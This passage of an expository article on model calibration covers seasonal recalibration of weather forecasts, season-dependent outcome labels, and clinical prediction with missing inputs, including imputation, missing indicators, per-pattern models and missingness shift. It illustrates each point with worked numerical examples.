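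This quantity is a number rather than a yes/no event, so calibration takes a different form. For every place and time, each of six methods produced 19 slightly different forecasts. If a method is calibrated, the actual value is equally likely to fall below all 19, above all 19 or in any one of the 18 gaps between them. If it falls outside their range too often, the forecasts are too close together. The study's error measure, W₁, which is ideally 0, compares how often the actual value fell in each of these 20 positions with the equal shares expected under calibration.

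For five of the methods, the researchers corrected the spread of the forecasts with a temperature T:

corrected forecast = average + T × (original forecast − average).

As with a classifier, a larger temperature T means less confidence. The study fitted T on data from 2016, once using the full year and once without June to August, and tested both versions on June to August of 2017 and 2018. It then repeated this for December to February. Leaving out a season changed T by at most 1.4% and W₁ by at most 0.0012. The correction itself had a far larger effect. For one method, a temperature fitted without June to August still reduced W₁ in those months from 0.227 to 0.062.

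The sixth method, which the researchers developed themselves, was less stable. It adds randomness inside the network, and a single number controls the amount; higher numbers give less randomness. When the researchers left out December to February, the fitted number rose from 9 to 12. In those months, the forecast range narrowed by 11% and W₁ rose from 0.041 to 0.053. Leaving out June to August had no effect. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't show that their method's calibration transfers better than a temperature does.

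The results probably differ from those for the crop maps partly because of what the models had already learned. ClimaX had trained on complete years, and only the data for its correction lacked a season. Prithvi's crop version had learned from images spread across the growing season, so the off-season sets were unfamiliar to it. Those sets also lacked some of the information it needed. Winter weather data are a good basis for forecasting winter weather, but images of bare fields contain little information about which crop grows there in summer.

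Geography may also have helped. The southern hemisphere has winter during the northern summer, so a temperature fitted to global data from March to November is still fitted partly to winter data. The error measure also combines all places, so if the forecasts were too narrow in one hemisphere and too wide in the other, the errors could partly cancel, as the winter and summer errors do in the pneumonia example.

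The ClimaX result doesn't imply that temperature scaling would have fixed the crop maps' calibration. At Kearney, the model's in-season confidence already matched its accuracy almost exactly, so a temperature fitted on those images would be close to 1 and would leave the off-season ECE near 0.40.

### How weather forecasters correct for the season

Weather services have long dealt with forecast errors that vary over the year. They run a physical model of the atmosphere many times from slightly different starting conditions to produce a set of forecasts called an ensemble. They then use past forecasts and observations to correct the ensemble's average and spread. Many use only recent data so that the correction suits the season. The typical choice is a rolling window of the last 40 days, according to *Novel strategies of Ensemble Model Output Statistics (EMOS) for calibrating wind speed/power*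 (Casciaro, Ferrari and colleagues, 2021).

A correction fitted to a longer window of recent data has more data to draw on but lags further behind the season. Jewson (2004), in *Improving probabilistic weather forecasts using seasonally varying calibration parameters*, points out that a correction based on the last 90 days may be best for 45 days ago, and proposes fitting a seasonal curve to all the available data instead.

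To illustrate the size of the trade-off, suppose a temperature forecast's average error follows a smooth wave over the year, from 1°C too low to 1°C too high. Daily errors vary independently around that average with a standard deviation of 2°C.

| Data used for the correction | Largest seasonal error that remains | Standard error due to chance |
|---|---|---|
| Last 10 days | 0.09°C | 0.63°C |
| Last 40 days | 0.34°C | 0.32°C |
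| Last 90 days | 0.72°C | 0.21°C |
| One year, same correction every day | 1.00°C | 0.10°C |
| One year, seasonal curve | 0°C | 0.18°C |

A 10-day window follows the season closely but gives a very noisy correction. A 90-day window is less noisy, but it leaves most of the seasonal error uncorrected when that error is largest. The seasonal curve does well because the example assumes exactly the shape that it fits. Its standard error also keeps shrinking as years of data accumulate, while that of a 40-day window does not, because the window always contains the same number of days.

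Jewson's basic model predicts that the temperature on day i follows a normal distribution with an average of α + βmᵢ and a spread set by γ, where mᵢ is the ensemble's average forecast. In the seasonal version, each of the three parameters varies over the year. For example,

αᵢ = α₀ + αₛ sin θᵢ + α꜀ cos θᵢ,

where θᵢ is the day of the year expressed as an angle. The sine and cosine terms together can place the peak of the wave on any date. The model now has nine parameters instead of three.

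Jewson tested seasonally varying parameters on forecasts of the daily average temperature at London's Heathrow airport in 2002. He had already removed the normal seasonal cycle from the temperatures, so any improvement had to come from seasonal patterns in the forecast errors. The seasonal version was much better, especially for forecasts a few days ahead. Most of the gain came from letting α vary, which corrects forecasts that are too warm in one season and too cold in another. Varying the spread helped a little at short range, and varying β alone brought no real benefit.

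These results come from one weather station and one year, and Jewson fitted and scored the models on the same days. The scoring rule penalises extra parameters, but it cannot distinguish a seasonal pattern from a one-off change. If the weather centre had altered its forecasting model in mid-2002, the effect could have appeared as seasonal in the fitted curve. Jewson notes that such changes may have occurred.

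The same curve can be used to recalibrate a yes/no model if the constant b in Platt scaling follows it. In the pneumonia example, the intercept would be +0.35 in the winter half of the year and −0.46 in the summer half. A smooth wave would only approximate these values, because the risk in the example jumps between two levels.

Forecasters can also combine recent and older data. Casciaro and colleagues corrected wind forecasts at 69 stations in Italy, where errors depend on conditions such as wind direction. For example, a hill too small for the forecasting model to represent can cause errors when the wind blows from that side. They judged that learning a separate correction for each combination of conditions takes at least a year of data, so they fitted a detailed correction on a full year and then adjusted its output with a simple correction refitted on the last 40 days. They describe this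 combination as their best strategy.

Forecasts for some seasons can be better without statistical correction. In *Area-covering postprocessing of ensemble precipitation forecasts using topographical and seasonal conditions*, Friedli, Ginsbourger and Bhend (2019) studied rain forecasts in Switzerland. Correction improved one-day forecasts by 4.5% on average, on a score that measures the quality of the whole predicted distribution. But in summer and early autumn, when local thunderstorms are frequent and hard to predict, it often made the forecasts worse.

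The researchers tried changing the training period, adding seasonal terms and giving some past days more weight. The best method was to estimate from past data whether a correction would help at each station in each month, and to use the original forecast if not. This improved the score by up to another 1.7% on average but made calibration slightly worse, which is possible because the score also rewards precise forecasts.

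### Years that do not follow the calendar

Seasonal terms work only as long as the new year resembles earlier ones. *Machine learning forecasts for seasonal epidemic peaks* (Morbey, Todkill and colleagues, 2023) tests what happens when it doesn't. The researchers forecast how many calls NHS 111, a telephone health service in England, would receive about coughs in children under five. These calls are an early indicator of respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), which normally peaks in early winter. The researchers trained 288 models on data from 2013 to August 2019. Some models used no seasonal inputs, some used the month, and others used sine and cosine terms.

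The pandemic then disrupted the usual pattern, most likely because lockdowns reduced contact. In the winter of 2020/21, daily calls peaked at 409, compared with at least 1,884 in each of the earlier winters. A delayed wave followed, peaking at 2,589 calls on 31 May 2021.

| Period | Lowest peak error | Seasonal inputs in the best model |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2019/20 (typical) | 0.052 | Month |
| Winter 2020/21 | 0.138 | None |
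| Spring and early summer 2021 | 0.129 | None |

The peak error combines errors in the predicted date and size of the highest value in the next 28 days, with 0 being perfect. Models with seasonal inputs predicted a winter peak that did not occur. The following year, they predicted a fall to normal summer levels while calls were still rising. But on randomly selected days from the training years, the 12 models with the lowest daily errors all used sine and cosine terms. Those years had all followed the usual pattern, so testing on them could not reveal the weakness.

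The study measured the accuracy of peak forecasts, not the calibration of probabilities, but the cause of the failure would affect probabilities too. The month helps a model predict the spread of a virus only because schools, weather and social contact usually change with it, and in 2020 that relationship no longer held. A correction based on recent weeks would have adapted after a delay, while a fixed seasonal curve would have kept raising the predicted risk every winter until someone refitted it.

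### When the outcomes themselves depend on the season

Seasonal curves, rolling windows and month-by-month checks all rely on correctly recorded outcomes. In Islam and Mohammed's study, the way a company defined its outcomes created much of the apparent seasonal pattern. The company runs a marketplace for business services and used a model to predict which customers' spending would decline. Such customers don't formally cancel, so the company counted a customer as declining if their spending in the six months after a given date, divided by their spending in the six months before, was below a threshold.

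The two periods cover different parts of the year. A customer might spend $200 a month from April to September and $100 a month from October to March, every year. At the end of September, the previous six months add up to $1,200 and the next six to $600, so the ratio is 0.5. This looks like a steep decline, although the customer's yearly pattern hasn't changed. At the end of March, the ratio is 2, which looks like rapid growth. Islam and Mohammed prove that for any spending pattern that repeats exactly each year, the ratios for the twelve starting months multiply to 1, so unless all twelve equal 1, at least one is below 1.

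Of the 10,426 observations in the company's training data, the share labelled as declines ranged from 2.4% for dates in April to 9.3% for dates in October. About half of the declines no longer counted as declines when the researchers compared each six-month period with the same six months a year earlier. In three public datasets, on retail sales, Australian tourism and wholesale customers, the proportion that no longer counted was between 37% and 69%.

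The study reports event rates and AUROCs but not calibration, yet its results show a problem that calibration checks cannot detect. A model could predict a 9.3% risk in October and a 2.4% risk in April, match the recorded outcomes perfectly in both months, and still give wrong estimates of real decline. Treating the higher October rate as label shift and applying the prior-odds correction would raise the predicted risk of many customers who were only entering their quiet season.

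Adding the month as an input doesn't correct faulty labels, because the model then learns those labels more precisely. In simulated data where the researchers knew which customers were really declining, a model trained on the original labels had an AUROC of 0.44, worse than random guessing, and adding calendar inputs did not fix it. The same type of model reached 0.78 when trained on the year-over-year labels. On the company's own data, the new labels raised the AUROC from 0.767 to 0.864, but the researchers caution that the two figures measure how well the models predict different outcomes. The list of customers for account managers to contact shrank from 119 to 79.

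The year-over-year comparison needs more history, so it cannot label customers who joined recently. It can miss a customer whose spending fell and then settled at a lower level, since both years may look alike. When a customer's business is growing strongly, spending has to drop further from its recent level before the comparison shows a decline.

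## Predicting when some inputs are missing

A model can stay calibrated when an input is missing, although missing inputs were an early sign of deterioration in the clinical systems that Kopanitsa studied. Suppose half of all patients have a certain blood marker, and the risk of a disease is 45% with the marker and 5% without it. If testing is unrelated to risk, 25% of untested patients have the disease, so a prediction of 25% for each of them is calibrated, even though it no longer ranks them by risk. The model's actual prediction depends on how it handles the missing test result, and common methods give an untested patient anything from 5% to 45%.

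Many models in daily use have to make predictions when some inputs are missing. QRISK3, for example, gives a prediction even for patients without a cholesterol result (Sisk, Sperrin and colleagues, 2022, *Imputation and Missing Indicators for handling missing data*). The usual methods for handling missing inputs work only while inputs go missing in the same way as in the training data. *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems* illustrates this condition with synthetic data.

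### Why values go missing

Statisticians distinguish three missingness mechanisms, according to what the chance of a missing value depends on.

- Values are missing completely at random if the chance is unrelated to any of the data. Mertens, Banzato and de Wreede (2018), in *Construction and assessment of prediction rules for binary outcome*, give a plausible example, in which about half of a group of heart patients lacked one measurement because the measuring device had failed.
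- Values are missing at random if the chance depends only on recorded data. For instance, doctors may order more cholesterol tests for older patients. If every patient's age is on record, and testing is unrelated to cholesterol among patients of the same age, the untested values are missing at random.
- Values are missing not at random if the chance depends on something unrecorded, often the missing value itself. Staff may skip an oxygen measurement for a patient who looks well, so the missing measurements would have been better than average.

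This classification is mainly meant to show when an analyst can estimate a relationship, such as the effect of a drug, without bias. It was not designed for prediction. *Prediction with Missing Data* (Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima, 2026) explains why some methods that give biased estimates of a relationship can still give excellent predictions.

### Two probabilities for the same patient

Catoire and colleagues' explanation is that a model can aim for either of two probabilities:

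- the values-only probability, P(Y = 1 | recorded values)
- the pattern-aware probability, P(Y = 1 | recorded values, missingness pattern).

The pattern-aware probability also uses the fact that certain inputs are missing. (The paper's own names are "missingness-unconditional" and "missingness-conditional".)

One example is a model that predicts severe brain injury from whether a patient takes anticoagulants, drugs that reduce blood clotting. Patients with a brain injury often cannot say what they take, so a missing answer is itself a warning sign.

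Some invented figures show how much this can matter. Of 1,000 patients, 200 take anticoagulants. The risk of a severe brain injury is 25% for them and 10% for the others. Of the patients with such an injury, 60% cannot report their medication, compared with 10% of those without one.

| Medication record | Patients | With brain injury | Values-only probability | Pattern-aware probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
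| No anticoagulants | 680 | 32 | 10% | 5% |
| Anticoagulants | 155 | 20 | 25% | 13% |
| Missing | 165 | 78 | 13% | 47% |

The pattern-aware probability is the share of patients with a given record who have the injury, so it is calibrated in every row. The values-only probability is wrong in every row, although it averages 12.8% over all 1,000 patients, close to the true rate of 13%. For patients who can't report their medication, it equals the injury rate among all patients, which is far too low for this group.

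The two probabilities agree if the missingness pattern is unrelated to the outcome among patients with the same recorded values. They differed in data that Catoire and colleagues collected from 678 accident victims at a trauma centre in Bordeaux. One input, whether a patient needed extra oxygen, was missing for 33% of the severely injured and 14% of the others. As a result, 40% of the patients without this information had severe injuries, compared with 18% of those with it. If staff had mainly skipped the measurement for patients who looked well, one would expect it to be missing less often for the severely injured.

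### Why the pattern-aware probability is easier to learn

A model can learn the pattern-aware probability under any missingness mechanism, because the training data always contain the recorded values and the pattern of missing ones. For patients without a medication record, the analyst only has to count how many had a brain injury. The estimate applies to future patients as long as their information is missing for the same reasons.

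The values-only probability for people on anticoagulants is harder to learn because it covers everyone who takes these drugs, including those who could not say so. The records do not show which of the 165 patients who could not answer were taking them. If all 78 with a brain injury took anticoagulants and none of the other 87 did, the risk for people on these drugs would be 42%. If all of the other 87 took them and none of the 78 did, it would be 8%. More data of the same kind would not narrow this range.

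We can recover the correct risk for patients on anticoagulants if we assume that, among patients with the same outcome, the ability to report is unrelated to the medication. Of the 52 patients with a brain injury who reported, 20 took anticoagulants, so the same proportion of the 78 who did not report would be 30 people. Among patients without the injury, 135 of the 783 who reported took them, which suggests 15 of the 87 who did not report. Adding these estimates to the recorded cases gives 50 injuries among 200 patients on anticoagulants, the correct 25%.

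This assumption would be false if anticoagulants worsened bleeding and so made injured patients who took them more likely to be unconscious. Catoire and colleagues prove that an assumption of this kind is enough to learn the values-only probability when outcomes are fully recorded, and that it is weaker than assuming values are missing at random.

The outcome also makes the missingness mechanism harder to classify. The medication data are missing at random in the training set, where the outcome is recorded. But the outcome is still unknown when a doctor needs a prediction, so Sisk and colleagues classify this kind of missingness as missing not at random.

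### Filling in the mean

The blood marker example shows how the usual methods differ. The table covers the case where half the patients have not been tested, their results are missing completely at random, and the training data are unlimited.

| Method | Marker absent | Marker present | Not tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct probability | 5% | 45% | 25% |
| Model for complete data, mean filled in for prediction | 5% | 45% | 17% |
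| Model trained on data with the mean filled in | 8% | 48% | 22% |
| One random draw | 5% | 45% | 5% or 45% |
| Average over many random draws | 5% | 45% | 25% |
| Missing indicator, or one model per pattern | 5% | 45% | 25% |

With mean imputation, the analyst codes the marker as 0 or 1 and gives untested patients the average value, 0.5. A logistic model fitted to complete data then predicts a risk of 17% for them, because it averages the log-odds instead of the risks. The log-odds are −2.94 without the marker and −0.20 with it, and their average, −1.57, corresponds to 17%. The average risk among untested patients is 25%, since half have a risk of 5% and half have a risk of 45%.

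For normally distributed inputs, Muller, Scornet and Josse (2026), in *When Pattern-by-Pattern Works*, derive a formula that is within 3.6 percentage points of the correct probability:

σ(z / √(1 + πv/8)).

Here z is the log-odds after filling in the value expected from the patient's other inputs, and v is the remaining variance that the missing input contributes to the log-odds. Since the divisor is greater than 1, using z alone makes predictions too extreme. In one of the paper's examples, v is about 3.8, and a prediction of 88% should be about 78%. The correction resembles temperature scaling, but a single temperature would not suit all patients, because v depends on which inputs are missing and is zero for complete records.

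Analysts often fill in the mean before training as well, which lets the model adapt to it. In the marker example, this raises the prediction for untested patients to 22%. But a logistic model's log-odds must lie on a straight line across the marker values 0, 0.5 and 1, and the correct log-odds don't. As a result, the model now also overestimates the risk of tested patients by 3 points.

A more flexible model could treat 0.5 as a separate case, since no tested patient has that value. According to Catoire and colleagues, earlier research proved that a sufficiently flexible model with enough data learns the pattern-aware probability under almost any fixed rule for filling in missing values.

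### Drawing several plausible values

Multiple imputation replaces each missing value with several random draws from the values that the patient might plausibly have, given the recorded data. For an untested patient, half of the draws are 0 and half are 1. The model predicts 5% for the first kind and 45% for the second, and the average of these predictions is 25%. In general, the method approximates

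P(Y = 1 | recorded) = Σ P(Y = 1 | recorded, missing value) × P(missing value | recorded),

where the sum runs over all possible missing values. This is the values-only probability, so the result is calibrated within each pattern if the imputation and prediction models are right and the pattern carries no extra information about the outcome.

A single draw gives the patient a prediction of either 5% or 45%, by chance. Mertens and colleagues measured how much this matters for real patients. They predicted death within two years for 1,053 people receiving a treatment that coordinates the heart's contractions, and death within one year for 694 people with leukaemia who had received a stem cell transplant. They repeated each analysis ten times with new draws and looked at patients whose average prediction was between 20% and 80%.

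With one draw per missing value, the predictions for heart patients with incomplete records had a spread of 20.6 percentage points between repetitions, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the deviations from each patient's average. For the leukaemia patients, the spread was 15.3 points. Averaging the heart patients' predictions over more draws reduced it:

| Draws | Averaging the predictions | Averaging the model's coefficients |
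|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.4 points | 10.1 points |
| 100 | 2.3 points | 6.6 points |
| 1,000 | 0.8 points | 6.5 points |

Mertens and colleagues conclude that analysts should average predictions and may need about 1,000 draws, whereas most clinical studies use five to ten. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the advantage of averaging predictions, because that procedure also divided the patients into new cross-validation groups for every draw, while the other kept the same groups within each repetition. The grouping probably explains much of the remaining spread of 6.5 points, since patients with complete records had a similar spread of 6.9.

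The Brier score hardly differed between the two procedures. A score averaged over many patients can therefore look stable even when an individual's predicted risk depends heavily on chance.

### Whether the draws should use the outcome

Analysts also have to fill in missing values in the training data, where they know the outcomes. If they draw these values without using the outcome, the imputed markers are unrelated to the disease. Half of the patients recorded as having the marker then really have it, with a risk of 45%, and the other half are untested patients, with a risk of 25%. The model learns a risk of 35% for patients with the marker and, by the same calculation, 15% for patients without it.

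Draws that use the outcome avoid this. They assign the marker to 90% of the untested patients who have the disease and 37% of those who don't, matching the proportions among tested patients. The model then recovers the correct risks of 45% with the marker and 5% without it. A new patient's outcome is unknown, so draws for that patient can use only the other inputs.

Muller and colleagues tested these choices in simulations with five normally distributed inputs, each missing completely at random about 25% of the time. They trained logistic models on up to 50,000 cases and tested them on 15,000. To measure miscalibration, they calculated how much isotonic regression on the test set reduced the Brier score, then subtracted the reduction it gave for the correct probabilities, which they knew from the simulation. They also measured the average gap between the predicted and correct probabilities.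 The table shows the results for 50,000 training cases.

| Draws per missing value | Outcome used in training draws | Marker example | Miscalibration | Average error in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Calibrated overall | 0.000 | 10 points |
| 1 | Yes | Too extreme | 0.006 | 10 points |
| 100 | No | Too mild | 0.004 | 6 points |
| 100 | Yes | Calibrated | 0.000 | 1 point |

The marker example explains all four miscalibration results. When each missing marker value is filled in with one random draw, made without using the outcome, the patients with a predicted risk of 35% include both tested and untested patients, and 35% of them have the disease. Averaging the predictions over many draws gives the untested patients 25% instead. Only the tested patients with the marker still get 35%, and their actual risk is 45%.

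Sisk and colleagues seem to contradict the last row. In their simulations, leaving the outcome out of the imputation during training works better if the hospital also imputes missing inputs when it uses the model. The difference is probably because they made separate predictions for each imputed dataset instead of averaging them for each patient. That resembles using one draw, and leaving out the outcome also gave better calibration with one draw in Muller and colleagues' tests. If every input will be available when the model is used, Sisk and colleagues recommend including the outcome in multiple imputation during training.

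Sisk and colleagues also tested regression imputation, which fills in one value predicted from the patient's other inputs. They found that it can slightly outperform multiple imputation when inputs are missing while the model is in use. It is also easier for hospitals to use, because it needs only a stored formula, and it gives the same prediction every time. *Developing clinical prediction models*, a guide for researchers, reports evidence that regression imputation can work well but that multiple imputation tends to be more stable.

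### Missing indicators

A missing indicator is an extra input that is 1 if a value is missing and 0 if not. The analyst fills in the missing value and also gives the model the indicator:

logit P(Y = 1) = a + b × marker + c × indicator.

In the marker example, c is 0.47, which raises the prediction for untested patients from 17% to 25%. For the accident victims, a positive c would let the model predict 47% when the medication record is missing. Indicators are therefore a way to estimate the pattern-aware probability.

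A simple indicator changes the level of risk but not the weights of the other inputs, which often need to change too. Suppose a model has two normally distributed inputs with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.4, and each has a weight of 1. When the first is missing, the second carries some information about it, so the second's weight should rise to about 1.2 by Muller and colleagues' formula. If the missing value is filled in with the mean, the model can make this change only if it also has a term that multiplies the indicator by the second input.

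Indicators also add coefficients to estimate. In Muller and colleagues' simulations with only 100 training cases, adding indicators to mean imputation raised miscalibration from 0.008 to 0.016. The values were missing completely at random, so the indicators contained no useful information. Ehrig, Bullock and colleagues (2025), in *Imputation and Missing Indicators for Handling Missing Longitudinal Data*, note that recent work on data without repeated measurements also found little benefit from indicators.

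Sisk and colleagues found that indicators improved predictions in some cases but made them worse when missingness depended on the outcome. This is surprising, because a missing value is then especially informative. Their simulations included models meant for use only with complete data, which may partly explain the result. For example, if staff could always find out what the accident victims take, a model with an indicator would still predict a 5% risk for people not on anticoagulants, although their risk would now be 10%.

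### One model per pattern

An analyst can also fit a separate model to each missingness pattern instead of adjusting one model. The model for tested patients predicts probabilities of 5% and 45%, and the model for untested patients predicts 25%. Each model estimates the pattern-aware probability directly and is calibrated for its own patients if its formula suits them and there are enough of them.

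The formula may be a problem for logistic regression, because a risk that follows a logistic model when all inputs are present generally doesn't follow one exactly when some are missing. Muller and colleagues show that the error is small, at most 3.6 percentage points, if the inputs are normally distributed within each pattern of missing inputs and the outcome doesn't depend on the pattern once the inputs are known. The theorem allows missingness to depend on the missing values themselves, but it doesn't cover the accident victims, because a brain injury directly affects whether they can answer.

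Fitting a separate model for each pattern of missing inputs requires a lot of data. With 100 training cases, separate models had a miscalibration of 0.120, compared with 0.008 for mean imputation, but with 50,000 cases their miscalibration fell to zero. Ten inputs can produce 1,024 patterns, although most are usually rare. In 18 of the 20 real datasets that Muller and colleagues examined, the ten most common patterns covered more than 80% of the cases. In one of the exceptions, which had 300 cases and 186 patterns, separate models had an AUROC of 0.55, compared with 0.78 for multiple imputation.

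Catoire and colleagues compared the methods in simulations with two inputs, one of which was missing in up to 70% of cases. Separate models and multiple imputation with indicators came very close to the lowest possible error under all five missingness mechanisms tested. Multiple imputation without indicators came close to the best values-only prediction, except when missingness depended on the missing value itself. They measured squared error for a numerical outcome and did not investigate calibration.

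For the accident victims in Bordeaux, the reported Brier scores were 0.165 for separate models, 0.228 for multiple imputation and 0.299 for multiple imputation with indicators. Since 21.7% of the patients had severe injuries, predicting 21.7% for everyone would have scored 0.170. Separate models were hardly better than that constant prediction, and the other two methods were clearly worse than it, which is possible only if their probabilities were badly miscalibrated.

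Catoire and colleagues attribute the poor result with indicators to the lack of terms combining the indicators with other inputs. That doesn't explain why multiple imputation without indicators also did worse than a constant prediction. Logistic regression tested on patients from the same hospital should rarely do so badly, so something else in the analysis may have contributed.

### Trees that treat "missing" as a value

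A decision tree can use missing values without filling them in. It sorts patients into groups through a series of questions, and its prediction for each group is the share of training patients in that group who had the event. Any question can have "missing" as an answer. For the marker, the tree can first separate tested from untested patients and then divide the tested ones by their result, which gives predictions of 25%, 5% and 45%.

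The tree can also put untested patients in the same group as those without the marker. If half the patients are untested, this group has a risk of 18%, and the tree predicts that risk for everyone in the group unless it divides the group further. Catoire and colleagues report that sufficiently flexible models of this kind learn the pattern-aware probability under any mechanism, but a tree with a limited number of questions may stop before it separates the patterns.

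### Calibrated overall but not within a pattern

The tree that groups untested patients with those without the marker is perfectly calibrated overall. The same happens when a hospital's software records a missing test as a negative result. Consider 2,000 patients:

| Patients | Number | With the disease | Prediction | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested, marker absent | 500 | 25 | 18.3% | 5% |
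| Not tested | 1,000 | 250 | 18.3% | 25% |
| Tested, marker present | 500 | 225 | 45% | 45% |

Of the 1,500 patients with a prediction of 18.3%, 275 (18.3%) have the disease. Both points of the reliability diagram are on the diagonal and the expected calibration error is zero. Yet the model underestimates the risk of untested patients by 7 percentage points and overestimates the risk of patients with a negative test by 13.

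Muller and colleagues' simulations contain similar cases. With 50,000 training cases and values missing completely at random, mean imputation had a miscalibration of 0.000, but its probabilities were wrong by 8 percentage points on average. When the distribution of the inputs differed between patterns of missing values, a method that assumes values are missing at random also had a miscalibration of 0.000, but its average error was 12 points.

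These errors cancel out among patients with the same prediction, whether those patients have different patterns of missing data or the same one. In the simulations, results were also much worse for some patterns than for others. The rate of wrong classifications was 2 percentage points higher overall with mean imputation and indicators than with separate models, but about 5 points higher in two of the patterns.

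Prediction intervals can have the same problem. Fan, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction*, simulated ten inputs, each missing completely at random half the time, and filled in the missing values. They used a standard method to set intervals that should contain the true outcome 90% of the time. The intervals did so in 90.6% of cases overall, but in only 61.8% of cases with the worst pattern of missing inputs. Predictions are less certain when important inputs are missing, so intervals that are wide enough on average can be far too narrow for those cases.

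Checking calibration separately for each pattern of missing inputs leaves too few cases in some groups, as checking each month does. In the Bordeaux data, 424 patients had complete records, 93 lacked only the oxygen information, and the rarest pattern occurred in two patients. A practical compromise is to compare, for each input, all patients who lack it with all who have it, whatever else is missing. That would give 121 patients without the oxygen information, although errors in different patterns could still cancel out within this group.

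## When the pattern of missing data changes after training

A model that has learned what a missing value usually means can become badly miscalibrated when values start to go missing for a different reason. In *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022) use the term "missingness shift" for a change only in the process that hides some of the patients' data, while the patients and their risks stay the same.

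At one US healthcare provider, records showed only 40.5% of 121,329 adults tested for COVID-19 as vaccinated. Public health data put the region's true vaccination rate at between 75.7% and 90.3%. Many people had probably been vaccinated elsewhere, such as at a pharmacy, and the provider had no record of it. If the provider added a question about vaccination to its intake form, the recorded share would rise suddenly without any change in the patients' health.

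A broken sensor, a new record system that drops some results, or a decision to stop ordering a test can have similar effects. Sometimes an input was never widely available outside the research data. Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021) note in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* that routine health records tend to have more missing values than data collected for a study. A model built on study data can therefore be subject to missingness shift from first use.

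### A blood test that disappears

Suppose doctors order a blood test for the 40% of patients who worry them. Of the tested patients, 22% go on to have the event, compared with 2% of the others. The overall risk is 0.4 × 22% + 0.6 × 2% = 10%. A model that has learned these figures is calibrated, and it predicts a 2% risk for a patient without a test result.

Then an outage hides everyone's test results. All patients now look untested, so the model predicts a 2% risk for each of them, but their average risk is still 10%. The calibration intercept rises from 0 to +1.69.

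A partial outage also does damage. The table assumes that it hides results at random among the tested patients.

| Share of results lost | Patients without a result, per 1,000 | Model's prediction for them | Their true risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 2% | 2% |
| 10% | 640 | 2% | 3.3% |
| 25% | 700 | 2% | 4.9% |
| 50% | 800 | 2% | 7% |
| All | 1,000 | 2% | 10% |

When a quarter of the results disappear, the share of patients without a result rises only from 60% to 70%, but the risk in that group more than doubles. The opposite error, overestimating risk, is also possible. If the hospital started testing everyone, a model that used only whether a patient was tested would predict a 22% risk for every patient.

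A model that ignored the missingness pattern would avoid these errors, but it would predict less well while the pattern is stable. Two simple models that don't use the test's actual result illustrate this trade-off. One predicts 2% or 22% depending on whether there is a result, and the other predicts 10% for everyone.

| Brier score | Uses the pattern | Ignores the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 0.080 | 0.090 |
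| During a full outage | 0.096 | 0.090 |

On this measure, using the pattern helps unless the outage lasts more than 60% of the time. But the average score doesn't show how the harm is distributed. A clinic that treats patients whose predicted risk is above 5% would normally treat 400 of every 1,000, including 88 of the 100 who will have the event. During the outage it would treat nobody. With the constant prediction of 10%, it would always treat all 1,000, so it would miss no one who will have the event but would also treat the 900 who will not.

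The hospital could avoid this choice if its records showed, for each missing result, whether a doctor had ordered the test. Even during the outage, patients with a missing result have a risk of 2% if nobody ordered the test and 22% if a doctor did.

### Why some changes in missingness are harmless

Some outages leave a model calibrated. Zhou and colleagues prove that if the model's inputs show which values are missing, the pattern-aware probability is the same in training and in use when values go missing completely at random, or for reasons that depend only on inputs that are always recorded. The change is then only a covariate shift. In the blood marker example, testing was unrelated to risk, so if an outage hid every result, the group without results would still have a risk of 25%.

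*Non-Invariance in Nested Prediction Models under Selective Predictor Availability* (Delord, 2026) gives a real example from intensive care, where doctors measure blood lactate when they suspect sepsis or a failing circulation. If their decision to test depends only on inputs that the model already has, the tested patients have the same risk as other patients with those inputs, however selective the testing is. The risks can differ if doctors also order the test because of signs of disease that the model's inputs don't include.

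Even in the harmless case, the new data may contain a pattern of missing values that was absent from the training data. If a hospital tested every patient over 60 while the training data were being collected, those data contain no patient of that age without a result, and the model can only extrapolate when a later patient over 60 has not been tested.

Filling in the missing values doesn't solve the problem when the tested patients are a selected group. Suppose an analyst fits a model to the tested patients, then draws the missing results from the tested patients' results. Predictions for the untested patients then average 22%, 20 points above their true risk. Because the untested make up 60% of all patients, the average error across everyone is 12 points. Delord proves that under this kind of imputation, the average error always equals the difference between the tested patients' risk (here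 22%) and the overall risk (10%). During the outage, the imputed predictions would still average 22%, while the model that had learned from the pattern of missing data would predict 2%, and the correct figure would be 10%.

Delord suggests checking for such selection with a logistic regression that uses the risk model's inputs and other recorded signs of disease to predict whether a patient had the test. If these other signs predict testing after allowing for the model's inputs, the tested patients probably differ from untested patients in ways that matter. The check can't detect selection for reasons that nobody recorded.

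### When a missing value looks like a zero

The vaccination records don't distinguish unvaccinated patients from those whose status is unknown, so the model can't learn a separate risk for missing values. As a result, better record-keeping can make its predictions worse. In an invented example, 80% of patients have had the vaccine, but the records show only half of those vaccinations. The risk of severe illness is 2% with the vaccine and 12% without it.

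| Per 1,000 patients | Patients | Severe illness | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded as vaccinated | 400 | 8 | 2% |
| Not recorded, before the new form | 600 | 32 | 5.3% |
| Not recorded, after the new form | 200 | 24 | 12% |

The new form identifies everyone who has had the vaccine. The model still predicts a 5.3% risk for people without a record, although their risk is now 12%.

Zhou and colleagues show how an analyst can correct this without new outcomes if values go missing completely at random. The missingness rates themselves are impossible to determine from such data, because a true share of 50% with half the values missing looks the same as a true share of 25% with none missing. But the analyst needs only the ratio between the recorded shares,

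recorded share in use ÷ recorded share in training = (1 − mᵤ) / (1 − mₜ),

where mₜ and mᵤ are the missingness rates in training and in use. Here the recorded share doubled from 40% to 80%. The 400 newly recorded patients must have come from the 600 without a record, and under the assumption they had the same 2% risk as the 400 recorded earlier. Removing them and their eight cases leaves 24 cases among 200 patients, or 12%.

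If the recorded share falls instead, the analyst can randomly delete more values from the training data and refit the model. A drop from 40% to 30%, for example, requires deleting a quarter of the recorded vaccinations.

The correction depends on an assumption that can't be confirmed from the new inputs. If the old records had been complete and a vaccination campaign had doubled the true share, the recorded share would have risen in the same way. But the risk among people without a record would have stayed at 5.3%, and the correction would have wrongly raised the prediction to 12%.

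Without correction, the loss can be very large. In one example the paper constructs, with a numerical outcome, two inputs normally offset each other, and then one goes missing. A linear model that still reacts to the other input can have a squared error many times that of always predicting the average.

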